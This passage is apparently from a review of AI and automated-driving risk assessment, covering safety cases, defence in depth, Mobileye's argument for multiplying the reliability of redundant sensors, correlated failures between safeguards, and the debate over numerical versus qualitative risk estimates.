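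Probabilities are still hard to combine when they are given as wide bands. If the probability of each of three steps is known only to within a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of up to a thousand. Assessors have to narrow that range by judgement when they choose a single band for the whole scenario.

The method also differs from the plant calculation in that its final report card gives the highest risk level found in any scenario instead of the sum. This prevents many minor risks from hiding a severe one. However, the reported level would be the same for one scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 as for ten such scenarios, although the second system would be about ten times as likely to cause that harm. Readers can see the difference only in a separate table that counts the scenarios at each level. An owner who wants to compare a total accident frequency with a target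 cannot use the highest level to do so.

### Developers' safety cases

Most structured work on AI accident scenarios has been about *safety cases*, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For example, a developer might argue that its model lacks the skills to help with a serious cyberattack, or that safeguards would stop anyone from using the model for one.

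Murray and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their safety frameworks. These frameworks mainly set capability thresholds and specify the safeguards required at each one, but they do not limit the probability of harm. A developer can therefore meet its own requirements without estimating how often all its safeguards would fail together.

Developers also appeal to *defence in depth*, the principle of using several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing an accident. Dung and Mai found the principle in Google DeepMind's plans to prevent misuse and in OpenAI's account of its approach to safety. They knew of no earlier work devoted to identifying which alignment techniques share failure modes. The principle is sound, but it does not justify multiplying failure probabilities. Developers can provide better evidence by testing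 several safeguards on the same cases, as Anthropic did with its command classifier and human testers.

A qualitative safety case raises the same problem of dependence as a numerical one. Suppose an argument needs all ten of its claims to hold, and each is 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten hold is about 60%. If they tend to be true or false together, it could be as high as 95%. If no two are ever false together, it is only 50%. Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of combining confidence in claims often assume independence without good reason. They hope that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation will still allow confident conclusions, but a simulation can only reproduce the dependence that analysts put into it.

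### Mobileye's case for multiplication

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has argued for multiplying the reliability of two learned safeguards. It uses one perception system with only cameras and another with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Each system should be able to support safe driving by itself.

Testing the two systems separately is meant to reduce the amount of testing. If each system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the mistakes are independent, both systems make one in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. By the test-size rule, showing this directly would take 300 million hours of driving without a joint mistake, while testing the systems separately would take 30,000 hours each.

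Multiplying two times between failures does not strictly give another time between failures, because the product is in square hours. The calculation works if each hour counts as one demand and a joint failure means that both systems fail in the same hour. If mistakes last only seconds, most pairs of mistakes in the same hour will not overlap, so if the systems fail independently, the calculation overstates how often both fail at once.

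Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye give the mathematical argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They do not require perfect independence. It is enough that

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le c\,p_1p_2$$

for some modest number *c*. They think this is plausible because different sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while metal objects that confuse radar need not confuse a camera. Fog can affect both cameras and lidar, but a camera is more likely to miss an object and lidar to report one that isn't there.

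These are good reasons to expect less dependence than between two camera systems, but they do not establish a value for *c*. With the figures above, *c* = 10 would mean one joint failure in 10 million hours. To support that claim directly, the company would need 30 million hours without a joint failure. Collecting the camera system's mistakes and checking whether the other system also failed on them would take just as long, because the company would need 3,000 such mistakes without a joint failure, and the camera system makes one in 10,000 hours. Verifying the independence condition by driving therefore takes as many hours as the test it was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to redundant software decades earlier.

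Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, found correlated errors between neural networks that performed the same task on images of digits, even when the networks had separate training data and different designs. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to reduce the required test data as much as independent errors would. Images of digits are much simpler than traffic, so the results provide little evidence about the value of *c* for Mobileye's systems. They do support both the company's choice of different sensors and the objection to assuming that those sensors' errors are independent.

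The separate failure rates are uncertain too. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of situations a self-driving car will meet, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. If Mobileye tested both systems on roads that were easier than average, both measured rates would be too low. A threefold error in each would become a ninefold error in their product.

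Burton therefore thinks that a measured failure rate will usually need support from other evidence, such as studies of the model's weaknesses and of how well later checks catch its errors. ISO 21448, the standard for road vehicle hazards that arise when no part is broken, requires numerical acceptance criteria. It allows engineers to divide these criteria among subsystems such as perception, but this does not make the subsystems' failures independent.

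If the car brakes whenever either perception system detects an obstacle, the systems' false detections add up, like the false alarms of other combined safeguards. If each system makes one false detection every 10,000 hours, the car will brake unnecessarily about once every 5,000 hours. Requiring both systems to agree would make unnecessary braking rare, but a miss by either system could cause a crash. If both systems send their output to the same program for planning the car's movements, neither arrangement protects against a mistake in that program.

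### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of quantitative estimates value them partly because they can be proven wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks. If damage then stays level, the analysts know they have to revise the model. A prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute. Numbers also let regulators set limits, as in American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. When two experts disagree, they can compare their estimates for each step to find where they differ.

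The main objection is that AI assessments lack the data that make such limits meaningful in other fields. Murray and colleagues rely on expert opinion because few recorded harms can be linked directly to AI, and they warn that their method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses. Their scenarios also favour kinds of attack that have happened before. They defend this for forecasts of about a year, but it seriously limits assessments of systems that may create new kinds of risk.

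Qualitative arguments avoid invented precision and, unlike failure rates, can explain why a safeguard should work. But Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a safety case can fail because of one bad claim, and that its writers may define the setting so narrowly that they leave out important risks. Assumptions can also be harder to notice in words than in numbers. A statement that "ten layers of protection" make an accident very unlikely may sound reasonable, but few readers would accept a probability of one in ten billion without asking for evidence that the layers fail independently.

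The case for using numbers is strongest when assessors can measure the quantities, such as the share of dangerous actions that two safeguards both miss in a realistic test, and weakest when a very low overall estimate comes from multiplying many judgements.
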